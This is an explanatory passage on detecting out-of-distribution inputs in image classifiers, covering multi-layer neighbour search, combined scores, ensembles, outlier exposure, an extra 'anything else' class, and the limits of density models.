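Yang and colleagues therefore use two representations in turn. They first reject images from other domains by their distance to the 50th nearest neighbour among pretrained DINOv2 features, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. A second detector then checks the remaining images using the trained classifier's features. This works well for the digit among the X-rays, but a new disease whose features resemble those of a known one in both networks would still get through.

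### More layers and combined scores

Searching several layers makes sense because two inputs that match at a late layer can still differ at earlier ones, as the metamers generally did. Sitawarin and Wagner saw something similar with an altered 6 that DkNN labelled as a 5. Most of its first-layer neighbours were still 6s, but nearly all its last-layer neighbours were 5s.

Li and colleagues tested the last hidden layer, so a detector that searches earlier layers could have a lower error than their oracle. However, their point about irrelevant features applies more strongly to early layers, which respond to colour, lighting and position as well as to anything that marks an input as unfamiliar. Without OOD examples, we do not know which layer to trust. In the example with x₁ and x₂, searching more layers helps only if the first layer preserves x₂.

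Li and colleagues also tested adding a feature-based score to one based on the logits. The sum of Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence beat either score alone for some networks on textures, but had no clear advantage on plants or ImageNet-OOD. They object that the logits are computed from the last layer's features, so both scores fail when those features are indistinguishable for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

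The logits also introduce errors. Ordinary photographs that show several objects often get low confidence, and softmax-type scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. ImageNet networks were also as confident about striped textures as about ordinary images. Some of that confidence may be justified, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found zebras among the striped textures.

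Their language example is weaker. A model trained on one natural language inference dataset accepted about 95% of the examples from another, SNLI, as ordinary. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training dataset, so a detector of new classes arguably should accept its examples.

Another common suggestion is to average many versions of a network, because they should disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement reflects uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer. In their three-class test, a Bayesian model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as training data increased, until it performed close to a single network. This is compatible with Raina and Schmah's large gain from averaging, which came with only 1,000 training examples.

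### Training with sample outliers

The most direct way to make a network keep x₂ is to give it a reason to. In outlier exposure, the network trains on some OOD examples alongside the ordinary ones. The loss is

loss = ordinary classification loss + α × (loss for not giving every class equal probability on the outliers)

where α sets how much the outliers count. If the outliers include inputs such as (1, 500), the network can no longer ignore x₂. If there is also an x₃ that never varies among the training examples or the outliers, it still has no reason to use that.

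Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of the test sets that contained new classes, but not on handwritten digits, probably because they are so unlike the outlier photographs. Hein and colleagues' training on noise had a similar limit, since it left their network confident about CIFAR-100 images.

Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and by more than 10% on images of the same ten classes that came from other sources or had added blur, noise or similar distortions. Li and colleagues argue that the training makes the network uncertain about a wide range of inputs, including some that it should classify correctly. Outlier exposure might therefore be a poor choice for a street camera that has to work at dusk.

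A related remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. They accept that an extra class is the most natural way to train a classifier for the right task, but they object on practical grounds that the examples have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive later, and nobody can list those in advance for a task like driving. The objection is much weaker where people can list them, such as the four or five wrong kinds of document that customers keep uploading.

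### A separate density model

A density model learns how common different inputs are, regardless of class. Trained on the pairs (x₁, x₂), it would give (1, 500) a density near zero, regardless of which features the classifier ignores. It therefore seems to measure directly how unfamiliar an input is.

Li and colleagues object that a low density is still not the same as a high probability of being OOD. By Bayes' rule,

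p(OOD | x) is proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the overall density. A model of the ordinary data supplies no information about the numerator, which is how common x is among unfamiliar inputs. If those inputs are spread evenly, much as Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes, the numerator is constant and ranking by density is enough. Because neighbour distance is itself a density estimate, the objection applies to it even when the representation has lost nothing.

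In a one-dimensional example, ordinary inputs have a mean of 0, unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A terrible model, with its centre far to the left, ranks larger numbers as more unusual and gets 0.921, but only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to be on the right. If their mean were −2, the terrible model would score 0.079 and the perfect model would still score 0.855. The example proves that the best density model need not be the best detector for a particular set of unfamiliar inputs, but not that density is useless.

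The evidence from real images is stronger. Li and colleagues trained density models of several sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. Beyond a certain point, models that fitted the faces better were worse at detection. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected plants reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It often reconstructed textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them. Earlier work they cite found that the densities some models assign to raw images depend mainly on correlations between nearby pixels, so an unfamiliar object with ordinary-looking pixels can get a high density.

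Density also depends on how finely the model categorises its inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that tracks breeds will rate any dog as far more unusual than any cat. A model that only distinguished dogs from cats would avoid this, but someone would have to decide beforehand that species matters and breed does not. That choice would not suit a user who wants a warning about new breeds.
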